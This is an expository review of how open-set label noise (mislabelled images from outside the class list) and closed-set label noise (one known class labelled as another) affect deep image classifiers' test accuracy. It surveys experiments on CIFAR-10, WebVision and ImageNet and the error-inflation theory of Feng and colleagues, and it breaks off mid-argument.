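# How Open-Set and Closed-Set Label Noise Differ in Their Effect on the Generalisation of Deep Networks

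## Wrong labels inside and outside the set of classes

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers today are deep networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training means showing the network many labelled images and changing the weights until its answers match the labels. The network generalises well if it also correctly classifies images that were not in the training set. Almost every large training set contains some wrong labels, called label noise, which usually lower accuracy on new images. The size of this drop may depend on what the mislabelled images show.

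A mislabelled image may belong to another class on the list. It may also show something that the list leaves out altogether. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, named this the open-set noisy label problem and proposed a training method for it. Their example is a dataset with only two classes, jasmine (the plant) and cat (the animal):

| What the image shows | Labelled "jasmine" | Labelled "cat" |
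|---|---|---|
| Jasmine | clean | closed-set noise |
| Cat | closed-set noise | clean |
| Anything else | open-set noise | open-set noise |

Jasmine and cat are the *known classes* here. Any other class with images in the training set is an *outside class*. In *closed-set noise*, an image of one known class has the label of another, such as a cat labelled "jasmine". In *open-set noise*, an image of an outside class has the label of a known class. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a zoo map and a cartoon character.

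Whether a mislabelled image counts as closed-set or open-set noise depends on the list of classes. Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Open set label noise learning with robust sample selection and margin-guided module*, use CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. A dog labelled "cat" is closed-set noise there, because "dog" is one of the ten classes, and a leopard labelled "cat" is open-set noise. Adding "leopard" to the list would make the same image, with the same label, closed-set noise. Wang and colleagues concede that the boundary is often hard to draw in practice, because an outside class can look very much like a known one.

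An image with a closed-set label error belongs to another class in the set, so a good enough method could find that class and correct the label. An open-set image fits none of the classes, as Albert, Arazo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Embedding contrastive unsupervised features to cluster in- and out-of-distribution noise*, so no label in the set can be correct for it.

### Noise rates and transition matrices

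The *noise rate* is the share of training examples with a wrong label. Experimenters usually study its effect by corrupting a clean dataset at a rate they choose. The simplest method for closed-set errors is *symmetric noise*, which draws the wrong label uniformly at random from the other known classes. With K known classes and a noise rate η, a label stays correct with probability 1 − η and changes to each wrong class with probability η/(K − 1).

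Experiments differ in whether the randomly chosen replacement label can be the true one. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) drew the replacement from all classes, including the true one. With ten classes, a nominal corruption of 50% then leaves only 45% of the labels wrong. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2019) excluded the true class so that the nominal noise rate would equal the actual one. *Forget or Fine-tune?* (2026) is ambiguous, because its wording includes the true label among the options but its formula excludes it.

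Real annotators rarely spread their errors evenly. *Asymmetric noise* concentrates errors on similar-looking classes, so a cat is more likely to be labelled "dog" than "aeroplane", but the chance of each error is the same for every cat. In *instance-dependent noise*, the chance of an error also depends on the individual image, so a blurred cat may be more likely to be mislabelled than a sharp one.

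A *transition matrix* is a table of these probabilities, with one row for each true class and one column for each label. Both matrices below give a noise rate of 30% if the three classes are equally common.

| Noise and true class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "aeroplane" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, cat | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Symmetric, dog | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Symmetric, aeroplane | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
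| Asymmetric, cat | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, dog | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Asymmetric, aeroplane | 0 | 0 | 1 |

"Cat" is still by far the most common label for cats under the symmetric matrix, but under the asymmetric one it leads "dog" by only 55 to 45, and slightly more noise would make "dog" the majority label. The noise rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how misleading the labels are.

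Neither matrix has a row for an outside class such as "leopard". According to *Extended T* (2020), modelling open-set noise with a closed-set matrix leads to outside classes being mistaken for true ones, which harms classification. *Unveiling Open-set Noise* (Feng, Sebe and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each outside class its own row. The leopard row might be 0.8, 0.2 and 0 if 80% of leopards are labelled "cat" and 20% "dog". None of these labels is correct, so every outside image adds to the noise rate whatever label it carries. If a training set holds 900 images of known classes, 30% of them mislabelled, and 100 outside images, it has 270 closed-set errors and 100 open-set errors, for a noise rate of 37%.

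Even knowing the amount of each kind of noise is not enough to determine what a network will learn. Feng and colleagues show this with an ambiguous image that has a 10% chance of belonging to one known class, a 20% chance of belonging to another and a 70% chance of belonging to neither because it comes from outside the known classes. They give two matrices that both assign this image 0.7 open-set noise and 0.2 closed-set noise. Under one matrix, the image is labelled as the first known class with probability 0.55 and as the second with probability 0.45, while the other matrix swaps these probabilities.

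### How a network fits a wrong label

For each image, a classifier outputs one probability per known class, and these probabilities add up to one. Training usually minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which for a single image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the image's label. If p is 0.9 the loss is about 0.1, and if p is 0.01 it is about 4.6 (with natural logarithms). The formula has no term for the true class, so a network that correctly recognises a cat labelled "dog" has a large loss, and training changes the weights to make "dog" more probable. Training on an outside image, such as a leopard, also makes its given label more probable. The output has no entry for "none of these", so all of the leopard's probability has to go to the known classes.

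Zhang and colleagues gave every training image in CIFAR-10 a random label, so there was no general pattern to learn. A standard network still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. Fitting labels individually, whether or not they follow a general pattern, is called *memorisation*. The same network without regularisation (extra measures against overfitting) reached 85.75% test accuracy when trained on the true labels. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted about 95% of more than a million random labels. When the team corrupted only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share corrupted.

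Deep networks memorise mostly late in training. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels and tracked accuracy during training. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training labels, then declined as it fitted the rest. They interpret this to mean that the network first learns simple patterns that many images share and later learns the exceptions. They also found that some forms of regularisation, especially dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), slow memorisation without much harm to learning from real data.

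The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) offers a reason for this order. Each training image produces a gradient, which determines how the weights should move to reduce its loss. Correctly labelled cats produce similar gradients, which add up, whereas the gradients of mislabelled images conflict and partly cancel. This explanation seems to suit symmetric noise best. If 45% of all cats are labelled "dog", their gradients also add up, and the early phase offers much less protection.

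Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting weights on the same random labels. The networks' predictions came to match almost perfectly on the training images, but they increasingly diverged on unseen images even as each network's confidence rose. Random labels also took longer to fit. The paper's fitted curves imply that, for very large training sets, a network must train on each image about 35 times to reach 95% training accuracy on random labels, compared with about 10 times on true labels.

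Arpit and colleagues reported that larger noisy datasets take more passes to memorise, but Attri and Guth later found that the number of passes can fall as the dataset grows. Attri and Guth used different networks and images, and part of their effect depended on the batch size (the number of images per weight update) and the learning rate. Their networks also had only noise to learn from, whereas in a partly noisy dataset the memorised labels compete with a real pattern. The falling curves reported by Arpit and colleagues show that this lowers accuracy.

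### Peak accuracy, final accuracy and what the test leaves out

Accuracy can rise and then fall within a single training run. Jiang and colleagues define *peak accuracy* as the highest accuracy on clean held-out images at any point in training, and *final accuracy* as the accuracy on those images once training has converged. A large gap between the two suggests that the network learned a good general pattern early and that later memorisation damaged it.

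The gap between peak and final accuracy can be wide. In *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021) corrupted CIFAR-100, a 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10, with both kinds of noise at once. With 20% open-set and 20% closed-set noise, ordinary training peaked at 63.68% and ended at 55.52%. With 40% of each, it peaked at 41.39% and ended at 18.45%. A comparison of two kinds of noise can therefore give quite different results at peak accuracy and at the end of training. Finding the peak also requires a set of correctly labelled images, which someone working with cheap web data may not have. The gap is not always large, and Jiang and colleagues saw a much smaller one with wrong labels from the web than with symmetric noise.

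Both measures cover only the known classes, because researchers test the classifier on clean images from the same list of classes used in training. A network that has memorised a leopard as "cat" will probably call other leopards cats too, but this does not lower its test accuracy because the test contains no leopards. Open-set noise can lower the score only indirectly, by changing how the network classifies images of cats, dogs and aeroplanes. Closed-set noise puts wrong labels on the same kind of image that the test contains. This gives some reason to expect open-set noise to do less harm, but does not prove it, since the network uses the same weights for all images.

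### Where outside images come from

Images from outside the set of classes are mainly a by-product of cheap data collection. A team can avoid paying people to label pictures by searching the web for each class name and using the query as the label for the results. Others match the text around an image to a class name, or collect pictures by their Instagram hashtags. Words are often ambiguous, and Wang and colleagues note that a search for "jasmine" returns both the plant and a cartoon character.

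An ambiguous search term can also produce closed-set noise, if both of its meanings are in the set of classes. *WebVision Database* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes WebVision, a dataset built from Google and Flickr searches. Two of its classes are called "crane", the bird and the machine. A search for "crane" alone would have created closed-set noise by mixing their images, so the team searched for "crane bird", "crane truck" and "crane tower" instead.

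WebVision has more than 2.4 million training images for 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues asked three people to check the label of each image in a sample of 200,000 collected images. At least two people accepted the label for 66% of the images, and nobody accepted it for about 20%. Quality varied widely between classes, with 199 of 200 images passing for "tractor" and 24 of 200 for "lighter". Jiang and colleagues had people check 212,588 images, mostly from text searches, and found wrong labels on 67,029, or about 32%.

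Those checks covered only whether a label was right. In their 2021 paper, Albert and colleagues also sorted the errors by hand into open-set and closed-set noise, using three random samples of 2,000 images from the first 50 classes of WebVision. On average, 70.3% of the labels were correct, 24.4% were open-set noise and 5.3% were closed-set noise, so roughly four out of five wrong labels were open-set. The open-set share ranged from about 21% to 29% between samples, so the exact figure is uncertain, but open-set noise outnumbered closed-set noise in all three. The open-set share is probably also higher because only 50 classes were used. With all 1,000 classes, some of the same images would belong to a known class and count as closed-set noise.

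Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing pictures, came exclusively from a clothes database, and its errors are mostly confusions between one garment and another. Albert and colleagues (2022) describe its noise as closed-set only. A broad web search brings in many more images from outside the set of classes than a specialised source does, so how much it matters which kind of noise does more damage depends on the dataset.

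At equal noise rates, which kind of wrong label costs a network more test accuracy? And why do the published answers differ?

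## The view that open-set noise is as harmful as closed-set noise

The first experiments on open-set noise, by Wang and colleagues, suggest that an image from outside the known classes does at least as much damage as a mislabelled image of a known class. The argument for this view is that no relabelling can correct an outside image, and that fitting its label distorts features that every class depends on.

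The first part follows from the definition of open-set noise, since none of the known classes is correct for an open-set image. If a training set of animals and vehicles contains a photograph of a house number, a method that corrects labels can only replace one wrong label with another. Wang and colleagues write that such images are "still noisy even if their labels are corrected" to one of the known classes, and that they therefore keep harming what the network learns.

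The second part of the case concerns how a network shares its weights. Its earlier layers turn an image x into a list of numbers f(x), called *features*. The last layer then gives each class c a score, w_c · f(x) + b_c, and converts the scores into probabilities p_c. Only w_c and b_c belong to a single class, while all classes use the layers that compute f. For an image labelled y, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the features is

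Σ_c p_c w_c − w_y

Training therefore moves the image's features towards w_y and away from the weights of the classes that the network currently favours. Like the loss, this expression has no term for the true class, so a house number labelled "aeroplane" changes the features by the same rule as a cat labelled "aeroplane". The update also changes weights that the network uses to process real aeroplanes.

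This shows that outside images can do harm, but not how much. If the network gives images of house numbers features far from those of any animal or vehicle, it may be able to fit their labels with little effect on how it classifies animals and vehicles. The disagreement is largely about whether that separation happens by itself.

Later authors who treat outside images as harmful give similar reasons. Zhao and colleagues remove suspected outside images from training because these images may perturb the model and hurt generalisation, and because labels that do not fit the image make the model's predictions less certain. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that an image can have a high loss because it is hard, has a closed-set error or comes from an outside class. Sun, Yao and colleagues expect that the first two kinds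 can make a network more robust, but do not say the same of outside images.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Wang and colleagues replaced 40% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 with outside images, and left the labels and the size of each class unchanged. A class of 5,000 aeroplanes would become about 3,000 aeroplanes and 2,000 pictures of other things, all labelled "aeroplane". This is a *replacement design*, in which each outside image takes the place of a clean one.

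The outside images came from CIFAR-100, ImageNet32 (ImageNet shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels) and SVHN (photographed house-number digits). The team excluded any image whose class is also in CIFAR-10. Three more training sets instead used CIFAR-10 images severely damaged by adding random noise, by turning 75% of the image black or white, or by shrinking the image to 4 × 4 pixels and enlarging it. These damaged images fit the definition of open-set noise less well because they began as pictures of known classes. For closed-set noise, the team used symmetric noise at the same rate of 40%.

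The network was small by today's standards, with six convolutional layers (which scan an image for local patterns) and one fully connected layer. It trained for 100 passes through the data without augmentation, the usual practice of varying the images with random crops and flips. With plain cross-entropy training, it scored as follows on the clean CIFAR-10 test set:

| Training set | Test accuracy (%) | Points lost |
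|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84.85 | – |
| 40% closed-set noise (symmetric) | 62.38 | 22.5 |
| 40% open-set noise, CIFAR-100 | 62.92 | 21.9 |
| 40% open-set noise, ImageNet32 | 58.63 | 26.2 |
| 40% open-set noise, SVHN | 56.44 | 28.4 |
| 40% damaged, random noise | 61.96 | 22.9 |
| 40% damaged, black or white areas | 57.40 | 27.5 |
| 40% damaged, low resolution | 56.93 | 27.9 |

Open-set noise reduced accuracy more than closed-set noise in five of the six cases. The exception was CIFAR-100 noise, with which accuracy was only half a point higher than with closed-set noise. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, but they report both 79.28% and 79.77% for their own method at what appear to be identical settings, so differences of this size can arise by chance. The gap of almost six points between SVHN and closed-set noise is harder to attribute to chance.

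The experiment also supports the claim about repair. Under 40% closed-set noise, the best of four methods for correcting labels or losses gained 16 points over plain training, but when the noise consisted of SVHN images, the best gained only half a point.

The design compares the two kinds of noise fairly evenly, because about 30,000 images keep a correct label in either case. It is less suited to explaining the fall in accuracy from 84.85%, because the training set lost 20,000 clean images and gained 20,000 outside ones, and either change could have lowered accuracy. Training on the remaining clean images alone would have separated the two effects, but Wang and colleagues do not report such a run.

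### A method that keeps outside images apart

Wang and colleagues propose a method that looks for images that seem out of place in their labelled class, pushes their features away from those of the other images and gives their labels less influence instead of correcting them.

It finds suspects with the *local outlier factor* (LOF), which compares how crowded an image's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The comparison takes place within each labelled class and uses the features just before the final layer. If N(x) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of x, and d(x) is the local density around x (the inverse of its average distance to those neighbours, with very short distances rounded up), then

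LOF(x) = average over x′ in N(x) of d(x′) / d(x)

A value near 1 means x's region is about as dense as its neighbours' regions. A value of 3 means the neighbours' regions are on average three times as dense, so x is probably an outlier. The team set k to half the size of the class. Detection starts after two passes through the data and repeats every ten passes. The method adds up each image's LOF values from all rounds so far, converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1, and treats the image as suspect if the score exceeds 0.5.

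A *contrastive loss* then acts on pairs of images. If D is the distance between the features of two images, the loss for the pair is

- ½D² if both images seem clean and have the same label, which draws them together
- ½ max(0, α − D) if they have different labels or if only one of them is a suspect, which pushes them apart until they are at least α from each other.

The method leaves pairs of suspects alone, because two outside images with the same label may have nothing in common.

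Finally, each suspect image gets a weight of one minus its outlier score in the cross-entropy loss. A suspect image with a score of 0.8 has a fifth of the weight of a clean image. The total loss is the sum of the reweighted cross-entropy and the contrastive loss. As the features improve, outliers become easier to detect, which improves the features further.

With 40% open-set noise, the full method reached 79.28% accuracy with noisy images from CIFAR-100, 79.38% with ImageNet32 and 77.73% with SVHN. Its accuracy was about the same under 40% closed-set noise, at 78.15%.

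### What the ablation reveals about the harm

Wang and colleagues also ran an *ablation*, removing or changing one part of the method at a time. All of these runs used CIFAR-100 images as the open-set noise.

| Treatment of suspected images | Contrastive loss | Accuracy at 20% noise | Accuracy at 40% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced weight (full method) | yes | 81.96 | 79.28 |
| Zero weight | yes | 79.27 | 76.03 |
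| Full weight | yes | 76.97 | 74.45 |
| New class, "unknown" | no | 78.34 | 73.11 |
| Deletion | no | 76.22 | 68.40 |
| Reduced weight, detection only once | yes | 77.52 | 70.31 |
| No detection | yes, by given label | 76.17 | 63.50 |

At 40% noise, deleting the suspects scored 11 points below the full method. The deletion run also lacked the contrastive loss, so this gap does not by itself show that outside images are worth keeping. With that loss in place and the suspects' weight set to zero, accuracy was 76.03%, so ignoring the suspects' labels accounts for only about three of the 11 points. Wang and colleagues explain that some suspects are clean images near the border between two classes, which are especially informative, and deletion removes these too. Deletion still beat plain training by more than five points.

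Moving the suspect images to an "unknown" class scored 4.7 points higher than deleting them, with no contrastive loss in either run. The images were useful once their labels were no longer false, which fits the idea that the harm comes from forcing an outside image into a known class rather than from the image itself.

The run with full weight most directly tests the claim about shared features. The network still had to fit the suspects' labels as closely as any others, but the contrastive loss kept the suspects' features away from those of clean images. Accuracy was 74.45%, compared with 62.92% for plain training. Much of the damage therefore seems to depend on outside and clean images having similar features. However, the contrastive loss might also improve this network's features without noise. The run without detection cannot rule this out, because its contrastive loss drew outside images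 towards the clean images that shared their label.

None of these runs shows how much accuracy the network lost from having fewer clean images. The full method's 79.28% suggests that this was the smaller part of the loss, since it came within six points of the clean result with the same training set. *Forget or Fine-tune?* includes this control for a different network, a ResNet-18 trained with augmentation. Using only the remaining clean CIFAR-10 images, it reached 93.77% with 30% of the images removed and 90.98% with 60% removed. A smaller network without augmentation probably needs its clean images more, but missing data alone seems unlikely to explain a loss of 22 points. The same paper also reports 95.11% with the outside images left in, which conflicts with the idea that they do great harm, although this result calls for caution because the score is identical at both noise rates.

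### Larger networks and web images

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the problem persists at a larger scale. They chose 200 ImageNet classes at random as the known classes and mixed in images from the other 800 until these images made up 20% of each known class. The training set had about 290,000 images. This time they used augmentation and two much larger networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3.

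With plain training, ResNet-50 reached a top-1 test accuracy of 58.51%, and Inception-v3 reached 60.73%. The full method raised these figures to 70.29% and 71.43%, so plain training fell more than 10 points short even with modern networks and augmentation. It is unclear how much of this gap the outside images caused, because the team reports neither a clean baseline nor a run with closed-set noise. They also point out that some ImageNet classes look so alike that images from the 800 outside classes may act partly as closed-set noise.

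Their last experiment comes closer to measuring the features. They trained networks on about 1.2 million images from Google searches, without removing any wrong results. Then they froze every layer except the last, which they retrained from scratch on the correctly labelled CIFAR-100 training images. Any difference in the final accuracy must therefore come from the features the networks had learned from the web images. On the CIFAR-100 test set, ResNet-50 scored 57.32% after plain training and 67.90% after the full method, and Inception-v3 scored 53.82% and 64.21%.

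So plain training on web data left the networks with worse features than they could have had. The experiment does not show that open-set images caused this, because the web images contained an unknown mixture of both kinds of noise, and the contrastive loss may again have improved the features regardless of the noise.

### Reports of harm since 2025

Several recent papers still describe open-set noise as a serious threat to accuracy. In *Learning with Open-world Noisy Data via Class-independent Margin in Dual Representation Space*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2025) give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs whose training set contains lions labelled "cat" and wolves labelled "dog". They plot the accuracy of an existing method for noisy labels under 80% symmetric noise, with and without open-set images, and conclude that these images significantly degrade it. This result shows that open-set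 noise does harm when added to already extreme closed-set noise, but the experiment does not compare equal amounts of the two.

The most frequently repeated figures come from two noisy versions of CIFAR-100. One has only closed-set noise, and the other, CIFAR80N-O (which Pan and colleagues call CIFAR80N), also has outside images. Zhao and colleagues list these accuracies for plain training:

| Nominal noise | Closed-set noise only | With outside images |
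|---|---|---|
| 20% symmetric | 35.14 | 29.37 |
| 50% symmetric | 16.97 | 13.87 |
| 80% symmetric | 4.41 | 4.20 |
| 40% asymmetric | 27.29 | 22.25 |

The version with outside images scores lower in every row, by more than five points in two of them. But it has only 80 known classes, and its nominal noise rate excludes the outside images, so a nominal 20% is actually 36%. At least part of the gap may therefore come from more noise.

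These figures also predate the papers that report them. Zhao and colleagues took their baselines from a 2021 paper by Yao and colleagues on a method called Jo-SRC. Sun and colleagues report the same values for plain training and state that they mainly copied the results of existing methods. Pan and colleagues report the same CIFAR80N values. The three tables therefore do not provide three independent findings of harm.

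The newer methods in these papers do not show the same gap. At a nominal 20% symmetric noise, the method of Sun and colleagues scored 65.49% with only closed-set noise and 67.81% with both closed-set noise and outside images. Pan and colleagues' method scored 67.11% and 69.61%. The second task is easier because it has 80 classes instead of 100, so these results do not prove that outside images are harmless, but a method designed to detect them seems able to prevent most of the damage.

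Another test by Pan and colleagues suggests the same. They added 50% symmetric noise to CIFAR-100, along with either 10,000 or 20,000 outside images. Doubling the number of outside images changed their method's accuracy from 62.33% to 63.25% when the images came from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and from 63.92% to 62.58% when they came from Places-365, a collection of scenes. An earlier method, SED, lost less than a percentage point in both cases. Without a run of plain training, we can't tell whether these methods handle outside images well or the images did little harm to begin with.

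Some of the newest papers assume that open-set noise is harder to handle without comparing the two kinds directly. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Content Diversity-guided Ambiguity Mitigation for Open-Set Noisy Label Learning*, see visual ambiguity as the central difficulty. They sharpen the boundaries between classes using written descriptions of what the images in a class share and how classes differ. *CANNE* (2026) describes open-set noise as "more challenging than standard closed-set noise", yet its method scores between 94.4% and 96.7% on CIFAR-10 under four mixtures of the two. The method uses CLIP, a network already trained on a large collection of images and text, to pick out reliable images, so its scores are little evidence of how the noise would affect an ordinary network.

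The best direct evidence that open-set noise is as harmful as closed-set noise therefore remains the 2018 CIFAR-10 experiment, but a study published a year later got a different result. In *Robust Inference via Generative Classifiers for Handling Noisy Labels*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2019) also replaced CIFAR-10 images with outside ones, but trained a much deeper network, which scored at least 79.01% with 60% open-set noise and only 55.42% with 60% symmetric noise.

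## The view that open-set noise does less damage at the same rate

Feng and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for results like that of Lee and colleagues, in which open-set noise did far less damage than symmetric noise. In their account, the difference arises because the test set contains cats but no leopards. A cat labelled "dog" corrupts the network's answers in a region where many test images fall, while a leopard labelled "dog" corrupts them in a region where hardly any do.

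To make this precise, Feng and colleagues compare two single images that have the same noise rate but different kinds of noise.

### The noise rate of a single image

Suppose there are A known classes and B outside classes, and let p_i be the true probability that an image x belongs to class i. For a clear photograph, one of these probabilities is close to 1. For an ambiguous one, they spread over several classes. The labels follow a transition matrix whose entry T_ij is the probability that an image of class i receives label j. Feng and colleagues give this matrix a row and a column for every class, known or outside:

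| True class | Label is a known class | Label is an outside class |
|---|---|---|
| Known | T_in (A rows, A columns) | 0 |
| Outside | T_out (B rows, A columns) | 0 |

The last column contains only zeros because every image in the training set carries the label of a known class. *Extended T* had already added outside classes to the matrix, but it gave them a single shared row, which loses information. If annotators label every leopard "cat" and every lorry "car", and the two are equally common, the shared row can only show that an outside image is equally likely to get either label. Feng and colleagues also allow the matrix to differ from one image to the next.

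The probability that x receives label j is the sum of p_i T_ij over all classes i. The noise rate of x then has an open-set part and a closed-set part:

O(x) = sum of p_i over the outside classes

C(x) = sum of p_i (1 − T_ii) over the known classes

C(x) depends on the matrix through T_ii, the probability that an image of class i keeps its correct label, but the matrix does not appear in O(x), because no label can be correct for an image from an outside class.

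### Error inflation

Even a perfect classifier makes some mistakes on ambiguous images. The best it can do is to choose the known class with the highest true probability. *Error inflation* is the extra error that noise causes beyond this minimum. If the network answers ŷ, and P(x) is the probability of sampling x, then

ΔE(x) = P(x) · (highest p_k among the known classes − p_ŷ)

Both terms in the brackets are probabilities of known classes, and the probabilities of all known classes sum to 1 − O(x). An image that is 95% likely to show an outside class can therefore add at most 5% of its sampling probability to the test error, whichever class the network predicts.

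The prediction ŷ depends on what the network learned in training, and Feng and colleagues analyse two extremes. In the *fitted case*, the network has learned the label probabilities of the noisy data without memorising individual labels, so it predicts the label that x was most likely to receive. In the *overfitted case*, it has memorised the label that x actually received and gives that label a probability of 1. They argue that real training ends between the two.

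The following example has three known classes and one outside class. Both images have a noise rate of 0.95.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities of classes 1, 2 and 3 | 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |
| True probability of the outside class | 0.95 | 0 |
| Labelling errors | outside class always labelled 2 | class 1 always labelled 2 |
| Open-set rate O(x) | 0.95 | 0 |
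| Closed-set rate C(x) | 0 | 0.95 |
| Probabilities of labels 1, 2 and 3 | 0.03, 0.96, 0.01 | 0, 0.98, 0.02 |
| Best answer | 1 | 1 |
| Answer in the fitted case | 2 | 2 |
| Error inflation, as a share of P(x) | 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92 |

The network gives the same wrong answer for both images, but the mistake causes 46 times as much inflation for image 2. Image 1 almost never counts in a test of the known classes, and when it does, class 1 is only slightly more likely than class 2. No other labelling of the outside class could push image 1's inflation above 0.02.

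Memorisation barely changes the result. Image 2 has a 98% chance of receiving label 2, where the penalty is again 0.92, and a 2% chance of receiving label 3, where it is 0.93. The penalty for image 1 is still at most 0.02.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Feng and colleagues generalise this into a theorem about two images that have the same total noise rate, O(x) + C(x), and are equally likely to be sampled. The theorem also assumes that each image has a dominant class, meaning that one class has a true probability close to 1. Under these assumptions, the image with the higher open-set rate has the smaller error inflation in both the fitted and the overfitted case.

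The result follows almost directly from the definitions. When one class dominates, O(x) must be close to 0 or 1. Image 1 has the higher open-set rate, so in the limit it is an outside image with O(x) = 1, and image 2 is a known-class image with O(x) = 0. The known classes have almost no probability left in image 1, so its inflation is close to zero. For the noise rates to be equal, the closed-set rate of image 2 has to be close to 1, which means that its true class almost never appears as its label. Both a fitted and an overfitted network will then misclassify image 2, so its inflation is nearly its whole sampling probability.

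This also shows that the equal-rate assumption is a strong one, because it applies to each image separately. The label of an outside image is always wrong, so its counterpart from a known class must almost always be mislabelled too. Ordinary closed-set noise is much weaker. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, an image of a cat keeps the label "cat" with probability 0.6 and receives each wrong label with probability about 0.04. "Cat" is still the most likely label, so a network in the fitted case classifies cats correctly and its error inflation is zero. Under symmetric noise below a certain rate, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on the noisy labels also makes the fewest on the true ones, a property learning theorists call *immunity*. Asymmetric noise is also harmless in the fitted case, as long as no wrong label becomes more common than the right one.

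So for a whole training set with 40% noise, the framework gives different predictions from those of the theorem:

| Noise in the training set | Fitted case | Overfitted case |
|---|---|---|
| 40% symmetric closed-set noise | no inflation | inflation of about 0.4 |
| 40% open-set noise | almost no inflation | almost no inflation |

In the overfitted case, the network has memorised a wrong label for about 40% of the known-class images, and open-set noise is clearly less harmful than closed-set noise. In the fitted case, the two are equally harmful. At realistic noise rates, the argument that open-set noise is milder therefore depends mainly on memorisation.

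### When no class dominates

Without a dominant class, the comparison can go either way. Feng and colleagues illustrate the problem with the ambiguous image described earlier, which has true probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 for two known classes, here called a and b, and 0.7 for an outside class. These are the two matrices that give it an open-set rate of 0.7 and a closed-set rate of 0.2:

| True class | Labels a and b, first matrix | Labels a and b, second matrix |
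|---|---|---|
| a (0.1) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 |
| b (0.2) | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Outside (0.7) | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Resulting label probabilities | 0.55, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.55 |

The best answer is b. In the fitted case, the network answers a under the first matrix, so the inflation is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 of the sampling probability. Under the second matrix it answers b, and there is no inflation.

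A second ambiguous image can reverse the theorem's result. Let its true probabilities be 0.5 for a, 0.4 for b and 0.1 for the outside class. Suppose images of class a keep their label 20% of the time, images of class b always receive label a, and outside images receive either label equally often. The open-set rate is then 0.1 and the closed-set rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8, for the same total of 0.9. Label a has a probability of 0.55, so a fitted network correctly predicts a. The inflation is zero for this image, but 0.1 under the first matrix for the first image, whose open-set rate is seven times as high.

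The dominant-class assumption is reasonable for most photographs in a curated collection, because they show one recognisable thing. It is weaker for web images, where it may be unclear whether a drawing or a toy belongs to a class. The assumption also concerns what an image shows, rather than what the network can detect in it. A tiny, blurred image of a leopard still shows only a leopard, so its error inflation is zero by definition. But if the network cannot distinguish it from a cat, fitting its label may still change the predictions for real cats.

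### What happens beyond a single image

To isolate the effect of noise, Feng and colleagues vary it on one image at a time and keep the rest of the data constant. This is a simplification, because most of the ways an open-set image could do harm involve other images.

This matters most in the overfitted case. The analysis concerns the network's prediction for an image whose label it has memorised, but the test set normally contains no exact copies of training images, so a memorised error can lower test accuracy only by affecting predictions for other images. The images most at risk from a mislabelled cat are other cats, while those most at risk from an outside image depend on where it lies in the network's feature space. *Unlocking the Power of Open Set* (2023) found that some outside images gradually merge into known classes during training. A leopard that merges with the cats might push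 some of them towards a wrong prediction if it is labelled "aeroplane", but not if it is labelled "cat".

Open-set noise can also do damage when its images lie far from the test images. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, house numbers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than symmetric noise did, although hardly any CIFAR-10 test image resembles a house number and the single-image argument would therefore imply very little damage. A small network that has to fit 20,000 arbitrary labels on house numbers may use capacity that it needs for the known classes, even if it never confuses house numbers with those classes.

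Error inflation also leaves out the clean data lost when outside images replace training images. Under closed-set noise, relabelled images stay in the training set, and the network may learn something about fur and ears even from a cat labelled "dog". This advantage of closed-set noise disappears if the outside images are added to a complete training set.

### Theories of learning from corrupted data

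A theory that covers these effects has to describe how a network learns from many images at once. Han, Huang and colleagues do this for label noise in a two-layer convolutional network in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*. Each example in their artificial data combines a *signal* that depends on its class with random noise that does not. They identify two key stages of training. In the first, the network fits all the clean examples perfectly.

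An outside image can enter such a model as an example that contains no signal from any known class. Suppose a linear classifier is trained with cross-entropy loss, initially gives all K classes the same probability, and the signals of different classes do not overlap. At the start of training, each cat labelled "cat" then raises the classifier's score for "cat" relative to "dog" on the cat signal by one step, and each cat labelled "dog" lowers it by one step. Cats with other labels and outside images do not change this relative score.

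With ten classes and 40% noise, the net push per image in the cat class is

- 0.60 if outside images have replaced 40% of the cats
- 0.60 − 0.40/9 ≈ 0.56 if the noise is symmetric
- 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 if all the mislabelled cats carry the label "dog".

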